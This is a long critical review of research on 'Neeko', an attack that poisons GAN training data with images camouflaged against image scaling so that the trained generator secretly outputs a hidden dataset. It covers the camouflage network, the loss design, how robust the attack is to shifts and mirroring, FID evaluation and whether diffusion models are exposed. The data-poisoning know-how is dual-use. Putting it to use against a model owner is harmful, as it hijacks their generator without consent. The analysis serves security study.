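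Chu and colleagues took the 25 dB threshold from Quiring and colleagues, who used it as a general rule for a strong match and didn't base it on what people notice. In their own tests, Quiring and colleagues counted an attack as a failure only below 15 dB. They also showed attack images to 36 participants and asked which of three kinds of object each image contained: the one in the cover image, the one in the hidden image, or an unrelated one. An attack succeeded if the participant picked only the object in the cover image. Against OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attacks succeeded once the scaling factor exceeded 5. Against Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, participants always spotted the hidden object.

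This is good evidence that people can't recognise the hidden picture at full size when the scaling factor is 8. It is weaker evidence that they can't tell something is wrong, because participants were asked to name objects, not to look for tampering. Isolated pixels that are 64 levels too dark are hard to see in hair or foliage, but easier to see on smooth skin, where they form a regular grid of dots, one every eight pixels. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) uses this regular spacing to build automatic detectors.

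### The Disguiser

Solving the quadratic program for 36,000 celebrity faces took Chu and colleagues about 4,985 minutes (three and a half days), or a little over eight seconds per image. An attacker would have to run the solver again for each new picture they wanted to hide. The researchers therefore trained the Disguiser to produce camouflaged images directly.

The Disguiser is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image into smaller, more abstract layers and then expands it back to full size. Shortcuts carry fine detail directly from the compressing half to the expanding half, which suits a task where most of the picture should come out unchanged. The six input channels are the red, green and blue channels of the cover image and those of the hidden image, which is first enlarged to the same size. The three output channels make up the camouflaged image.

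Two losses guide the training. One measures how far the camouflaged image C is from the cover image S, and the other how far the shrunken camouflaged image is from the hidden image T:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\|C - S\|_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\|\text{scale}(C) - T\|_1$$

Both losses use the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between pixels. The weight λ balances the two losses, and Chu and colleagues set it to 0.5 in the main experiments. A higher λ better preserves the cover image, while a lower one better preserves the hidden image. If λ is 0 or 1, one of the losses drops out and the image it preserves disappears.

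Weighting the two losses equally favors the hidden image if the software averages each loss over its own pixels, as is common. A change to one pixel in a block then counts 64 times as much in the small image's loss as in the large image's. This would push the Disguiser to match the hidden image almost exactly, even where that means a large change to the cover.

Chu and colleagues trained the Disguiser on 5,000 pairs of images, repeatedly reshuffling which small image went with which cover so that the network could not memorise particular combinations. This training does not involve the target GAN, so an attacker can complete it before knowing what kind of generator the owner will build.

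Training took under 300 minutes, and camouflaging 36,000 images took under 110 minutes more, which together is at least 90% less time than the solver took. Because training time doesn't depend on the number of images to be camouflaged, the Disguiser saves time only above roughly 2,200 images, unless the attacker already has a trained one. Quality was slightly lower, by an average of 0.64 dB in PSNR. The Camouflager's simpler encoder-decoder design did worse than the U-Net, by 1.62 dB with two layers and 2.19 dB with four.

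However, the comparison with the solver overstates the Disguiser's advantage. The main experiments use nearest-neighbour scaling, for which the best solution is to overwrite 1,024 known pixels. An ordinary computer can do that in a small fraction of a second, without a solver or neural network. The solver takes three and a half days because it applies a general method to a case that doesn't need it. A risk assessment should therefore assume that preparing the images takes almost no computing time.

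The Disguiser is easier to justify when no simple rule exists, as with scaling methods that blend pixels. The attacker only has to put a different scaling function into the loss. Chu and colleagues did this for bilinear and bicubic scaling, and the lower end of the PSNR range fell by 1.17 and 1.34 dB, respectively. An exact match to a bilinear window halfway between pixels should have lowered the PSNR by about 6 dB, so the Disguiser's match may have been looser. They don't describe their PyTorch scaling settings in enough detail to be sure. Changing the scaling method also affected how well the GAN learned each task.

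### Reusing the Disguiser on other images

Chu and colleagues had trained the Disguiser to hide cartoon avatars in celebrity faces, and they then applied it to other kinds of image without further training. They measured 1,000 images in each case. The error in the last column is the average L1 distance between the shrunken camouflaged image and the hidden one.

| Cover images | Hidden images | PSNR | Error in the small image |
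|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | Cartoon avatars (as in training) | 30.01 dB | 0.001 |
| Celebrity faces | Handwritten digits | 29.73 dB | 0.004 |
| FFHQ faces | Anime faces | 29.62 dB | 0.005 |
| Chest X-rays | Anime faces | 28.99 dB | 0.007 |

The error grows as the images become less like those in training, but stays tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in such code, even an error of 0.007 is less than two brightness levels out of 255. The drop of about 1 dB from avatars hidden in celebrity faces to anime hidden in X-rays is also small.

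This is roughly what one would expect, because with nearest-neighbour scaling the Disguiser has to learn which positions to overwrite, and those are the same whatever the pictures show. All four pairs used the same sizes, so the test doesn't show whether a Disguiser would work at another scaling factor. The result does mean that an attacker could train one on public photographs and use it on images that are hard to obtain in quantity, such as medical scans.

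The reported PSNR of 29.73 dB for handwritten digits is harder to explain. The digits are normally white on black, so most of the 1,024 pixels would have to become nearly black. On a face of medium brightness, that means changes of well over 100 levels and a PSNR of about 25 dB or less, whereas 29.73 dB corresponds to changes of about 67 levels. Chu and colleagues might have changed the digits' contrast or background before hiding them, but they don't mention it, so I would not rely on this figure.

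### Mirrors and one-pixel shifts

The hidden image depends on the exact positions of the altered pixels. Suppose nearest-neighbour scaling uses columns 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 248, and the attacker has altered the pixels in those columns. Mirroring an image 256 pixels wide from left to right moves column c to column 255 − c, so the altered pixels end up in columns 7, 15, 23 and so on up to 255. The scaling method still uses columns 0, 8, 16 and so on, which now contain only untouched pixels, so it produces a small mirrored face.

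A shift of one pixel to the right has the same effect, because it moves the altered pixels to columns 1, 9 and 17, where again none of them counts. Only shifts by a multiple of eight pixels bring them back into line. The same holds for rows, so only one in 64 combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts leaves the hidden image visible. In an ordinary photograph, a one-pixel shift is almost imperceptible, and mirroring leaves the picture looking natural. This sensitivity to small changes fits the failures that Chu and colleagues show, which affect images from both the solver and the Disguiser.

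Neither change erases anything. The mirrored image still contains all the altered pixels, and starting from column 7 instead of column 0 recovers the hidden picture, reversed. An auditor who doesn't know the alignment can try all 64 starting positions in a block with very little computing.

The effect of mirroring also depends on which pixels in each block the scaling method uses. Some methods, such as OpenCV's bilinear scaling at a factor of 8, are centred halfway between columns 3 and 4 of each block. Mirroring moves column 3 to column 252 and column 4 to column 251, which these methods also use, so the hidden picture would survive in reversed form. Mirroring training images is therefore not reliable protection.

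### Replacing the shrinking step with a decoder

In the version of the attack that Chu and colleagues call Robust Neeko, a decoder replaces the fixed scaling function in the Disguiser's loss. The decoder is a small neural network that shrinks the full-size image, and the second loss compares its output with the hidden image. The Disguiser and the decoder are trained together from scratch, so the Disguiser learns to hide images in a way that this particular decoder can recover.

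The decoder has two convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes each output value from a neighbourhood of pixels, using the same weights across the image. Nearest-neighbour scaling reads one pixel from a fixed position in each block, so it loses the hidden image if the content moves. The decoder can use a whole area of pixels, and the Disguiser can spread the information about one hidden pixel over several cover pixels. After a small shift, much of that information is still in the area the decoder reads. Chu and colleagues outline this explanation, but they don't analyse what the decoder learned or describe training it on shifted or mirrored images.

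Chu and colleagues tested the variant on 100 camouflaged training images and 100 images from a hijacked generator. They shifted and mirrored the images, ran them through the decoder, and sorted the recovered small images by eye. All of the recovered images resembled the hidden dataset, with slight artefacts. This clearly improves on the basic attack, but the test was fairly lenient. They do not report how far they shifted the images or any numerical error for the recovered ones, and they did not try rotation or rescaling.

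They also report no control in which the decoder processed clean images, so they can't rule out that the trained decoder adds some of the cartoon-like appearance itself. Most of the content probably does come from the camouflaged image, because a decoder with only two layers has little capacity to store pictures, but running it on a few hundred untouched faces would easily have settled the question.

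## Why a trained generator reproduces hidden images

If 30% of a GAN's training images are camouflaged, the distribution that its generator learns to match is a mixture:

$$p_{\text{data}} = 0.7\,p_{\text{clean}} + 0.3\,p_{\text{cam}}$$

Here p_clean and p_cam are the distributions of clean and camouflaged images. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof holds for any training distribution, so the ideal generator matches the whole mixture. It produces a camouflaged image 30% of the time, with the altered pixels where they were in the training images. Shrinking a large batch of its outputs should give about 70% small faces and 30% avatars. This doesn't require any particular latent vector, so the attack needs no trigger.

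The same theory shows why a generator can't minimise the GAN objective if it ignores the camouflaged images. Suppose a generator reproduced the clean faces perfectly but never made a camouflaged one. The best discriminator would return 1 for every camouflaged image, because only the training set contains them. For clean images it would return 0.7/(0.7 + 1), or about 0.41, because they make up all of the generated images but only 70% of the training set. The GAN objective would then be about −1.15, while its minimum, −log 4, is about −1.39. The generator can reach that minimum only by producing camouflaged images in the same proportion as the training set. This calculation assumes a discriminator that always recognises the altered pixels, and real training may not reach the minimum.

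### The measured share of camouflaged outputs

Chu and colleagues tested the prediction by generating 10,000 images from a hijacked GAN for each pair of datasets and sorting them with a pre-trained classifier. The poisoning rate was 30% throughout.

| Original task | Hidden task | Share of outputs classified as camouflaged |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces, 128×128 | Cartoon avatars | 28.01% |
| Celebrity faces, 128×128 | Handwritten digits | 29.17% |
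| Celebrity faces, 256×256 | Cartoon avatars | 28.15% |
| Celebrity faces, 256×256 | Handwritten digits | 29.12% |
| FFHQ faces, 256×256 | Anime faces | 27.87% |
| Chest X-rays, 256×256 | Anime faces | 22.37% |

For faces, this is very close to what the mixture argument predicts. If the true share is 30%, the standard error for 10,000 images is about 0.46 percentage points. The two results for digits are therefore consistent with 30%, but those for avatars and anime are slightly too low for chance to explain.

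The classifier could account for the difference. If it misses a fraction a of the camouflaged images and wrongly flags a fraction b of the clean ones, a true share s appears as

$$s(1-a) + (1-s)\,b.$$

If the classifier missed 7% of the camouflaged images and flagged no clean ones, a true share of 30% would appear as 27.9%. Chu and colleagues don't report the classifier's error rates, so readers can't tell from the table which errors are the classifier's and which are the generator's.

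Some outputs may also be hard to classify because they fall between clean and camouflaged images. A generator is a continuous function of its latent vector, so moving gradually from a vector that gives a clean image to one that gives a camouflaged image should produce half-formed hidden pictures along the way. A classifier has to label these as either clean or camouflaged.

When chest X-rays are paired with anime faces, about a quarter of the expected hidden images are missing, and image quality is the worst of the six pairings. Chu and colleagues attribute such weak results to hidden tasks that are complex and very unlike the original one. That is plausible, but a single pairing can't show which of the two matters. Because anime faces are colourful, the generator would have to learn to produce isolated coloured pixels in otherwise grey X-rays.

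The share also doesn't measure variety. A generator that hid the same avatar in 28% of its outputs would score the same as one that hid thousands of different avatars in 28% of its outputs.

### Why undisguised images fail

An attacker could add uncamouflaged, full-size cartoons to a set of celebrity photographs. The mixture argument applies equally to these. Rawat and colleagues expect a generator trained on n normal images and p foreign ones to produce foreign images a fraction p/(p + n) of the time.

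They found this approach unsatisfactory in practice because the generator reproduced the foreign images reasonably well only when they made up at least 10% of the training set, and at that rate they were easy to notice and made training unstable. Chu and colleagues reject the approach for much the same reasons, though they report no experiment on it. Stealth is the clearer problem. At a poisoning rate of 30%, anyone who opened the training folder would see the cartoons. Even if nobody checked the folder, someone who looked at 20 generated images would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing no cartoons.

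Rawat and colleagues give a more general reason in a proposition about backdoored generators. They define two goals for the attacker:

- When the latent vector comes from a trigger distribution, the generator produces images from the attacker's target distribution.
- When the latent vector comes from the ordinary sampling distribution, the outputs follow the same distribution as the normal data.

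If no target image could also be a normal image, the attacker can achieve both goals only if ordinary sampling has zero probability of drawing a trigger vector. If that probability were q > 0, at least a fraction q of ordinary outputs would be target images, so the outputs would no longer follow the normal distribution.

A trigger that never occurs by chance is ideal for an attacker who can supply the latent vector. A data supplier can't choose that vector, so they need ordinary sampling to produce the hidden images often. If the images are undisguised, any share of them large enough to be useful to the supplier is also visible to the owner.

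Camouflage gets around this by weakening the second goal. A hijacked GAN does not meet that goal as Rawat and colleagues define it, because 30% of its ordinary outputs come from the wrong distribution. But those outputs look normal at full size, which is enough if the owner only views them that way. Camouflage also hides half-formed outputs, because an image halfway between a clean face and a camouflaged one is still a face, whereas one halfway between a face and an undisguised cartoon may look strange. Anyone who shrinks the images correctly or looks for the altered pixels would still detect the camouflage in a large part of the generator's ordinary output.

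### Whether real GANs learn such faint patterns

The mixture argument assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and a real GAN could conceivably learn the faces but treat the altered pixels as noise. Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020) provide independent evidence on this in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, their work on making fake images traceable to the model that produced them.

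The researchers first trained two neural networks, an encoder that hides a 100-bit code in an image and a decoder that reads it back. They used the encoder to put the same code into every image of a training set, trained a GAN on those images in the usual way, and ran the decoder on the GAN's output. They tested five GAN designs, including the first two versions of StyleGAN. The decoder got at least 98% of the bits right, compared with 50% for guessing, for every combination of GAN and dataset except one. The exception was ProGAN, an older design, trained on pictures of bedrooms, where the decoder got 93%. The code was invisible in generated images unless the difference it made was magnified about ten times.

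Messages hidden with two conventional tools, which alter the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses, did not carry over to StyleGAN2's images. Only 51% and 53% of the decoded bits were correct. Yu and colleagues suggest that a GAN's discriminator, being a deep network, picks up the kind of pattern another deep network creates, while hand-crafted changes don't transfer.

Neeko is a counterexample to that explanation as a general rule. Chu and colleagues also hijacked a GAN with images camouflaged by the quadratic-programming solver, which involves no neural network, and the hidden task worked about as well as with the Disguiser. The successful methods may have regularity in common. The solver always changes pixels at the same positions, and a neural encoder probably marks every image similarly. If the conventional tools wrote the code differently into each image, a GAN would have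 had no common pattern to learn. This is a guess, because neither set of experiments isolates regularity from the other differences.

The fingerprint results support Neeko only to a limited extent. Yu and colleagues' GANs had to learn one constant code present in every training image, whereas a hijacked GAN has to learn thousands of different small pictures, present in 30% of the images, and when to leave them out. A code can also be identified despite more errors than a picture can, since the chance of matching at least 75 of the 100 bits by luck is about 3 in 10 million. And the fingerprints survived moderate blurring and JPEG compression, so they can't have depended on isolated pixels the way the basic version of Neeko does. The results show that GANs can learn changes too faint for people to see, but the direct evidence that they can learn changes to single pixels still comes from the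 hijacking experiments.

### StyleGAN v3 and fixed pixel positions

A dark pixel surrounded by lighter ones is about the finest detail an image can contain, and GANs have not always reproduced fine detail well. Yu and colleagues cite several detectors that recognise fake images by their high-frequency content (detail that changes from one pixel to the next), which doesn't match that of real photographs. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* reports a close match for StyleGAN v3, better than for several earlier designs. But reproducing a hidden image also requires putting each detail in the right place, which matching the overall amount of fine detail doesn't guarantee.

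StyleGAN v3 seems poorly suited to placing dots at fixed pixels, because its designers set out to stop detail from sticking to the pixel grid. They made the generator equivariant, meaning that when its internal features move, the finished image moves by the same amount. To do this, they removed several accidental clues about position that earlier generators had used, such as image edges, per-pixel noise, and traces of the grid left by crude enlargement between layers.

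StyleGAN v3 can still produce a pattern at fixed positions. Its generator builds each image from a set of smooth waves across the canvas, which can work as coordinates. If the waves stay in place from one image to the next, the network can put a dot at the same point every time. The network can shift and rotate the waves for each image, but it learns when to do so from the training data, and aligned faces with a fixed grid of altered pixels do little to encourage it.

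Two other features of StyleGAN v3's design could allow the attack. The highest-resolution layers keep the finest detail because the generator has to match sharp training images. The discriminator is unchanged from StyleGAN v2, and nothing in it prevents it from favoring features at fixed positions. The StyleGAN v3 paper describes a likely example, in which the teeth don't move correctly when a generated head turns, perhaps because the discriminator favors front teeth at certain pixels. Such a discriminator could also reward a generator for putting altered pixels in the right columns. This account of how StyleGAN v3 learns the hidden task is an inference from its design, as Chu and colleagues do not examine the inside of a hijacked generator.

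StyleGAN v3's design may still make hidden images harder to learn. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* warns about training images shrunk by keeping single pixels, which gives them jagged edges. Such images are difficult for GANs in general and conflict with the smooth movement that StyleGAN v3 aims for. Camouflaged images contain similar abrupt changes. In line with this, the hidden images improved considerably when Chu and colleagues prepared them for bilinear or bicubic scaling, which can spread each hidden pixel over several pixels of the cover image. The original task suffered, however. Chu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger changes those methods make to the cover image. Either explanation fits, and both imply that nearest-neighbour camouflage is almost too faint for a GAN to learn well.

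One version of StyleGAN v3 also delays the attack slightly. To keep training stable, it blurs every image the discriminator sees, strongly at first and then less and less over the first 200,000 images. The blur would blend the altered pixels into their surroundings, but it disappears early in training, which leaves the generator plenty of time to learn those pixels.

### Choosing between clean and camouflaged outputs

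An attacker who uses random latent vectors has to discard most of the generator's output. When 28% of the outputs are hidden images, collecting 1,000 of them requires generating about 3,600 images. Chu and colleagues found that an attacker who can choose the latent vector can be more selective.

They labelled latent vectors according to whether the resulting image was clean or camouflaged, and trained a support vector machine on them. This is a classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups, here a flat one. Moving a vector at right angles to the boundary then changes the image from one kind to the other:

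$$z' = z + \alpha w$$

The direction w is perpendicular to the boundary, and α sets how far to move. A positive α moves towards camouflaged images and a negative α towards clean ones. The examples come from a generator of 128×128 faces with hidden digits. Chu and colleagues say the method can also steer the generator to specific classes. They show pictures but report no accuracy, so it is unclear how often the method works or how cleanly a flat boundary separates camouflaged images from clean ones.

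If the boundary were flat, very little steering would be needed. If each latent vector followed a standard normal distribution and 30% of them gave camouflaged images, the boundary would lie about half a standard deviation from the centre. Moving every vector by two standard deviations along w would then put 93% of them on the camouflaged side, without changing the other directions in the latent space.

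Camouflage therefore appears to be an ordinary image attribute, like age or a smile, which researchers have adjusted in GANs with the same kind of method. This also suggests that the two kinds of image occupy separate regions in the generator instead of being scattered at random. The attacker gains fairly little in practice. The method saves up to 70% of the generation work, which took little compute anyway, and the attacker could not use it through a web service that draws its own random vectors.

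### Whether diffusion models are equally exposed

Chu and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that Neeko could easily extend to any image generator, including diffusion models, because it alters only the training data, but they did not test this. The extension matters because popular generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, not GANs.

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to training images, then generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Like a GAN, it is trained to match the distribution of its training data, so the mixture argument applies in principle to a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. But noise hides the finest detail first, so such a model would have to learn the altered pixels mainly from training images with little noise in them. Whether it would learn them as well as StyleGAN does is an open question.

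Latent diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, have an extra step that is more likely to stop the attack. An encoder E first compresses each training image into a smaller set of numbers, and the diffusion model learns only from those. (They are also called latents, but they are a compressed image and not the random vector of a GAN.) A decoder R turns newly generated numbers back into pixels. Even a perfect diffusion model can only match the distribution of compressed images. Write R(E(x)) for a training image x after compression and reconstruction. A perfect model's outputs would follow

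$$0.7\,R(E(x_{\text{clean}})) + 0.3\,R(E(x_{\text{cam}})).$$

The attack therefore depends on whether a camouflaged image still turns into the hidden one after passing through the compressor. This seems unlikely for nearest-neighbour camouflage, because the compressor has to discard information and will probably discard isolated pixels that barely affect how the picture looks.

Research on watermarks gives this view some support. Companies and artists want hidden marks in their pictures to reappear in the outputs of any model trained on those pictures, a property researchers call radioactivity. *HMARK* (2025) distinguishes watermarks that alter pixels directly from those that alter a model's latent space or the visible content of a picture. Neeko's camouflage resembles the pixel type. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) examined existing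 watermarking methods for diffusion models and found that their marks did not survive the training of a new model, because the encoder erased them or they disappeared as the model learned to remove noise.

At least one result appears to be an exception. *BitMark* (2025) describes a watermark for a different kind of image generator, which produces a picture as a sequence of bits. It reports detection rates above 96% after Stable Diffusion 2.1 was fine-tuned on watermarked pictures, using a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked images. So a compressor does not remove every hidden pattern. But a detector can combine weak evidence from the whole image into a yes-or-no answer, whereas a hidden avatar must survive well enough for a person to recognise it.

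Visible patterns get through much more easily. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, had an automated system blend a company logo into training pictures, for example on a backpack, and left the captions unchanged. They fine-tuned SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, on these pictures and then requested images with prompts that didn't mention the logo. Averaged over eight invented logos, this is how often a logo appeared:

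| Share of training pictures with a logo | Outputs with a logo, general pictures | Outputs with a logo, tarot-card style |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.50% | 14.25% |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% |
| 100% | 45.00% | 39.68% |

The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on FLUX, a newer model. Another model that Jang and colleagues trained on pictures from a poisoned model also produced logos.

This is good evidence that poisoned data can change a diffusion model's ordinary output without a trigger, but weak evidence for Neeko. A logo is a connected, visible shape, so a compressor built to preserve how a picture looks should keep it. Each poisoned model also had to learn only one logo, repeated many times, while Neeko's generator has to learn a whole dataset of hidden pictures.

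The logo rates are also well below the poisoning rates, usually around half, while the rates for hijacked GANs nearly matched the poisoning rates. This is probably because Jang and colleagues started from models already trained on huge collections of pictures without the logo, whereas Chu and colleagues trained their GANs from scratch. Different prompts and errors in logo detection could also have contributed. The poisoning rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many outputs will be affected when an owner fine-tunes an existing model.

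The claim that diffusion models are equally exposed goes further than the evidence. The basic attack probably fails against latent diffusion models and might work against those that generate pixels directly. Robust Neeko is harder to judge, because its trained decoder might recover a hidden image that ordinary shrinking would miss. The basic attack is easy to test without training a generator, by passing some camouflaged images through a latent diffusion model's compressor, reconstructing them and shrinking the results. If no hidden images appear, even a perfect diffusion model using that compressor could not reproduce them.

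## What the experiments on hijacked GANs measured

In most of their experiments, Chu and colleagues trained StyleGAN v3 from scratch, with its basic settings and a 30% poisoning rate, and then scored the images it generated. The original task was to generate CelebA celebrity faces, FFHQ faces or chest X-rays. The hidden images were handwritten digits from MNIST (70,000 images), cartoon avatars from Konachan (44,766 images) or anime faces (63,632 images). With a scaling factor of 8, a 128×128 cover image held a 16×16 hidden image, and a 256×256 cover held a 32×32 one.

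The attack is generally described as adding camouflaged images to a clean set, but in these experiments the camouflaged images seem to have replaced clean ones. FFHQ contains 70,000 photographs, and the poisoned version also had 70,000 images, 21,000 of them camouflaged. This setup is closer to an attacker who supplies part of a dataset of agreed size than to an outsider who slips extra images into a finished one.

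### Three versions of FID

Chu and colleagues compute FID in three ways:

- Original FID compares generated images with clean training images. It is meant to show how well the original task survives.
- Stealth FID compares generated images with the whole poisoned training set, both clean and camouflaged.
- Hijacking FID compares small images with small images. It takes the generated images that are camouflaged, shrinks them, and compares them with the camouflaged training images after the same shrinking.

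Stealth FID has a misleading name, because it measures how closely the generator's output matches its training set, poison included. If an attacker added undisguised cartoons and the generator reproduced them faithfully, stealth FID would be low even though anyone could see the cartoons. The score is still useful because an owner who doesn't know about the poison can compare the output only with the poisoned set. A routine evaluation would therefore produce the stealth FID, and a low value would not alert the owner to the poison.

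The meaning of original FID is less clear than it looks. Chu and colleagues define it as a comparison with "synthetic images", which suggests all of the generator's output, but they discuss the results as if it covered only the clean outputs. If it covers everything, FID dilutes the effect of the camouflage. Suppose a generator reproduces both kinds of image perfectly and a share s of its output is camouflaged. Write m_clean and m_cam for the average Inception features of clean and camouflaged images. The first term of the FID between clean training images and the generator's output is then

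$$\|m_{\text{clean}} - \left[(1-s)\,m_{\text{clean}} + s\,m_{\text{cam}}\right]\|^2 = s^2\,\|m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{cam}}\|^2.$$

With s = 0.3, the mean term in FID is only 9% of what it would be for a set of only camouflaged images. The covariance term also changes, but in a less simple way. If original FID covers only the clean outputs, it doesn't measure the other 30%.

### Results by GAN and dataset

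These are the main scores that Chu and colleagues state as numbers or limits. A lower score is better in every column.

| GAN | Original task | Hidden task | Original FID | Stealth FID | Hijacking FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN v3 | Celebrity faces | Digits | 4.99 | Below 5 | Below 50 |
| StyleGAN v3 | Chest X-rays | Anime faces | Above 20 | Above 20 | 69.93 |
| StyleGAN v2 | Celebrity faces | Digits | 3.98 | 3.92 | 6.01 |
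| StyleGAN v2 | Celebrity faces | Cartoon avatars | 4.39 | 3.95 | 42.61 |
| WGAN | Celebrity faces | Digits | 69.33 | 72.76 | 38.86 |
| DCGAN | Celebrity faces | Digits | 91.03 | 103.22 | 47.51 |

The hijacked model's FID on its original task was 4.99, which is 1.36 higher than the 3.63 of a StyleGAN v3 trained only on celebrity faces. Chu and colleagues call this increase minor and report increases of at most 1.79 when the hidden task was simple or similar to the original one.

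An increase of 1.36 is not that small by the standards of GAN research. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) note that recent methods typically differed by less than one point on FFHQ. They also trained StyleGAN v2 three times on each of four versions of FFHQ, and the scores within each version varied by only ±0.09 to ±0.23. Chu and colleagues report no repeated runs, but if StyleGAN v3 is about as consistent, the increase is too large to be due to chance.

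The higher FID doesn't necessarily mean that the hijacked generator makes worse faces. Parmar and colleagues saved FFHQ photographs as JPEG files at quality 75 and compared them with the uncompressed originals. The copies looked the same, with a PSNR of at least 39 dB, yet the FID between the two sets was about 21. Changes that people can't see can therefore raise the FID substantially. If camouflage had a similar effect on the average features and affected 30% of the output, the first term of the FID alone would contribute up to 9% of 21, or about 1.9 points. The whole increase of 1.36 could therefore come from the altered pixels, with no loss of quality in the clean faces. Computing the FID between the clean and poisoned training sets would be a simple check that requires no GAN, but Chu and colleagues don't report this figure.

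The StyleGAN v2 results are the clearest in the table because they include all three scores for two hidden tasks. Hiding avatars instead of digits raised original FID by only 0.41 but hijacking FID from 6.01 to 42.61. At least by FID, the choice of hidden task has little effect on the owner's images and a large effect on the attacker's.

The evidence for the two older designs is much weaker. Hijacking added only 3.40 points to the clean DCGAN's score, but that score was already poor at 87.63. Heusel and colleagues reached 12.5 with a DCGAN on celebrity faces, which suggests that the design alone doesn't explain such a high score. Stealth FID was also higher than original FID, by 12.19 points for DCGAN and 3.43 for WGAN. If a generator had learned the camouflage well, its output should be closer to the poisoned set than to the clean one, making stealth FID the lower of the two. These GANs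 may have learned the faces better than the altered pixels. Sorting the outputs could also produce this pattern, if only clean outputs were used to calculate original FID.

The image sizes in these two experiments are also uncertain. The text of the full version describes 16×16 digits hidden in 256×256 faces, a scaling factor of 16, but the caption under the example pictures gives the faces as 64×64, a factor of 4. The caption seems more likely to be right, because 64×64 is the usual output size of a DCGAN. If so, the camouflage was about 6 dB easier to see. At either size, the experiments don't test the older designs at the factor of 8 used elsewhere.

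### How many camouflaged images the attack needs

Chu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate in two ways, both with avatars hidden in 128×128 celebrity faces. In one test, they kept the training set at 120,000 images and raised the camouflaged share from 20% to 80%. Original FID rose by only 3.36. The small increase is not very surprising, because a camouflaged face is still a face at full size, and the generator can learn from it what faces look like.

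In the other test, they kept 60,000 camouflaged images and added clean ones to grow the training set from 80,000 to 200,000 images. The stated poisoning rate fell from 70% to 30%, although 60,000 out of 80,000 is 75%. Hijacking FID rose by only 2.87. They concluded from this small rise that the number of camouflaged images matters more than their share of the training set.

That conclusion is reasonable within the tested range, but the fixed-number test stopped at 30%, and the lowest rate in either test was 20%. If only the number mattered, the same 60,000 images would also work in a collection of 6 million, at a rate of 1%. A GAN learns from small batches, and at that rate about 72% of batches of 32 images would contain no camouflaged image. The discriminator might then fail to learn the pattern. Nobody appears to have tested rates of 5% or 10%, so an owner can't assume they are safe, but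 the experiments don't show that the attack works at them either.

There are only 44,766 avatars, so a set of 60,000 camouflaged images has to repeat some of them, and a set of 96,000 uses each one more than twice on average. Beyond about 45,000 images, the attacker adds new covers but no new hidden pictures. The tests therefore can't separate the benefit of more camouflaged images from the benefit of more varied hidden pictures, and a larger avatar collection might have given different results.

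### Trading the owner's images for the attacker's

Several choices in preparing the camouflaged images improve the hidden task but worsen the original one. Chu and colleagues hid avatars in 256×256 celebrity faces and measured the following changes relative to a baseline, the U-Net Disguiser with nearest-neighbour scaling.

| Change from the baseline | Original FID | Hijacking FID |
|---|---|---|
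| Bilinear scaling | +2.65 | −21.88 |
| Bicubic scaling | +2.79 | −23.61 |
| Two-layer autoencoder as Disguiser | +1.87 | −4.44 |
| Robust Neeko, with a trained decoder | +3.42 | −10.72 |

The loss weight λ works the same way. Lowering it raised original FID and lowered hijacking FID, and raising it did the reverse. Replacing the Disguiser with the much slower quadratic-programming solver changed no score by more than 2 points. With the solver, original FID was 1.30 above the clean GAN's, and stealth FID was 3.79.

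Bilinear and bicubic scaling seem to offer the attacker a good trade-off, and part of the benefit may come from averaging. With nearest-neighbour scaling, an error in one generated pixel passes directly into the hidden picture, whereas bilinear scaling averages four pixels when it samples halfway between them. If their errors are independent, averaging halves the typical error, even if the attacker changes the cover image no more than before.

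Robust Neeko harms the original task more than bicubic scaling does and improves the hidden task by less than half as much. Its stealth FID also rose by 1.21. An attacker who expects to receive the generator's images unaltered would do better with bicubic scaling. The decoder is useful mainly if someone may shift or mirror the images, or if the attacker wants to keep others from recovering the hidden pictures.

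The comparison may also be unfair to the decoder. A caption in the full version labels the robust Disguiser as a four-layer autoencoder, whereas the baseline is a U-Net. In a separate test with ordinary shrinking, the four-layer autoencoder harmed the original task more than the U-Net did and did not improve hijacking FID. Some of the 3.42-point increase may therefore come from the autoencoder. A U-Net with a decoder might do less damage, and Chu and colleagues suggest that a more complex architecture could give a better balance.

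The two-layer autoencoder had a better hijacking FID than the U-Net, so the paper's summary overstates when it says the U-Net outperformed the old autoencoder "in every aspect of hijacking". The U-Net's advantage is that it disturbs the cover images less.

### Hidden tasks that went badly

Besides the poor result for anime faces in chest X-rays, Chu and colleagues report "unsatisfactory" preliminary tests that paired CelebA with LSUN Church, a collection of church photographs. They give no scores for those tests and don't say which collection supplied the covers.

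The researchers suggest two causes for the differences in hijacking FID, the hidden task's complexity and its distance from the original task. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because handwritten digits look nothing like faces yet gave the best hijacking FID in the table. Complexity seems more important, since a digit is a few strokes on a plain background while an anime face has many colours and small features. The most helpful test would be a complex hidden task that closely resembles the original one, such as photographs of faces hidden in photographs of other faces, but the experiments don't include one.

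Work by Parmar and colleagues provides some independent evidence that GANs only partly learn fine pixel patterns. They trained StyleGAN v2 on church photographs saved as JPEGs at quality 75. JPEG compresses images in blocks of 8×8 pixels, which happens to match the spacing of the altered pixels in Neeko at a scaling factor of 8. If the generator had fully learned the traces of compression, compressing its output should not have improved FID. But FID improved from 4.00 to 3.48 when they saved the generated images as JPEGs at quality 87, a milder compression than that of the training photographs. Parmar and colleagues infer that the generator had learned some of the traces but not all.

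Neeko requires more than this because the hidden picture differs from one image to the next. A digit stays readable if a few of its pixels are wrong, but the same errors can spoil a 32×32 anime face, whose eyes are only a few pixels wide.

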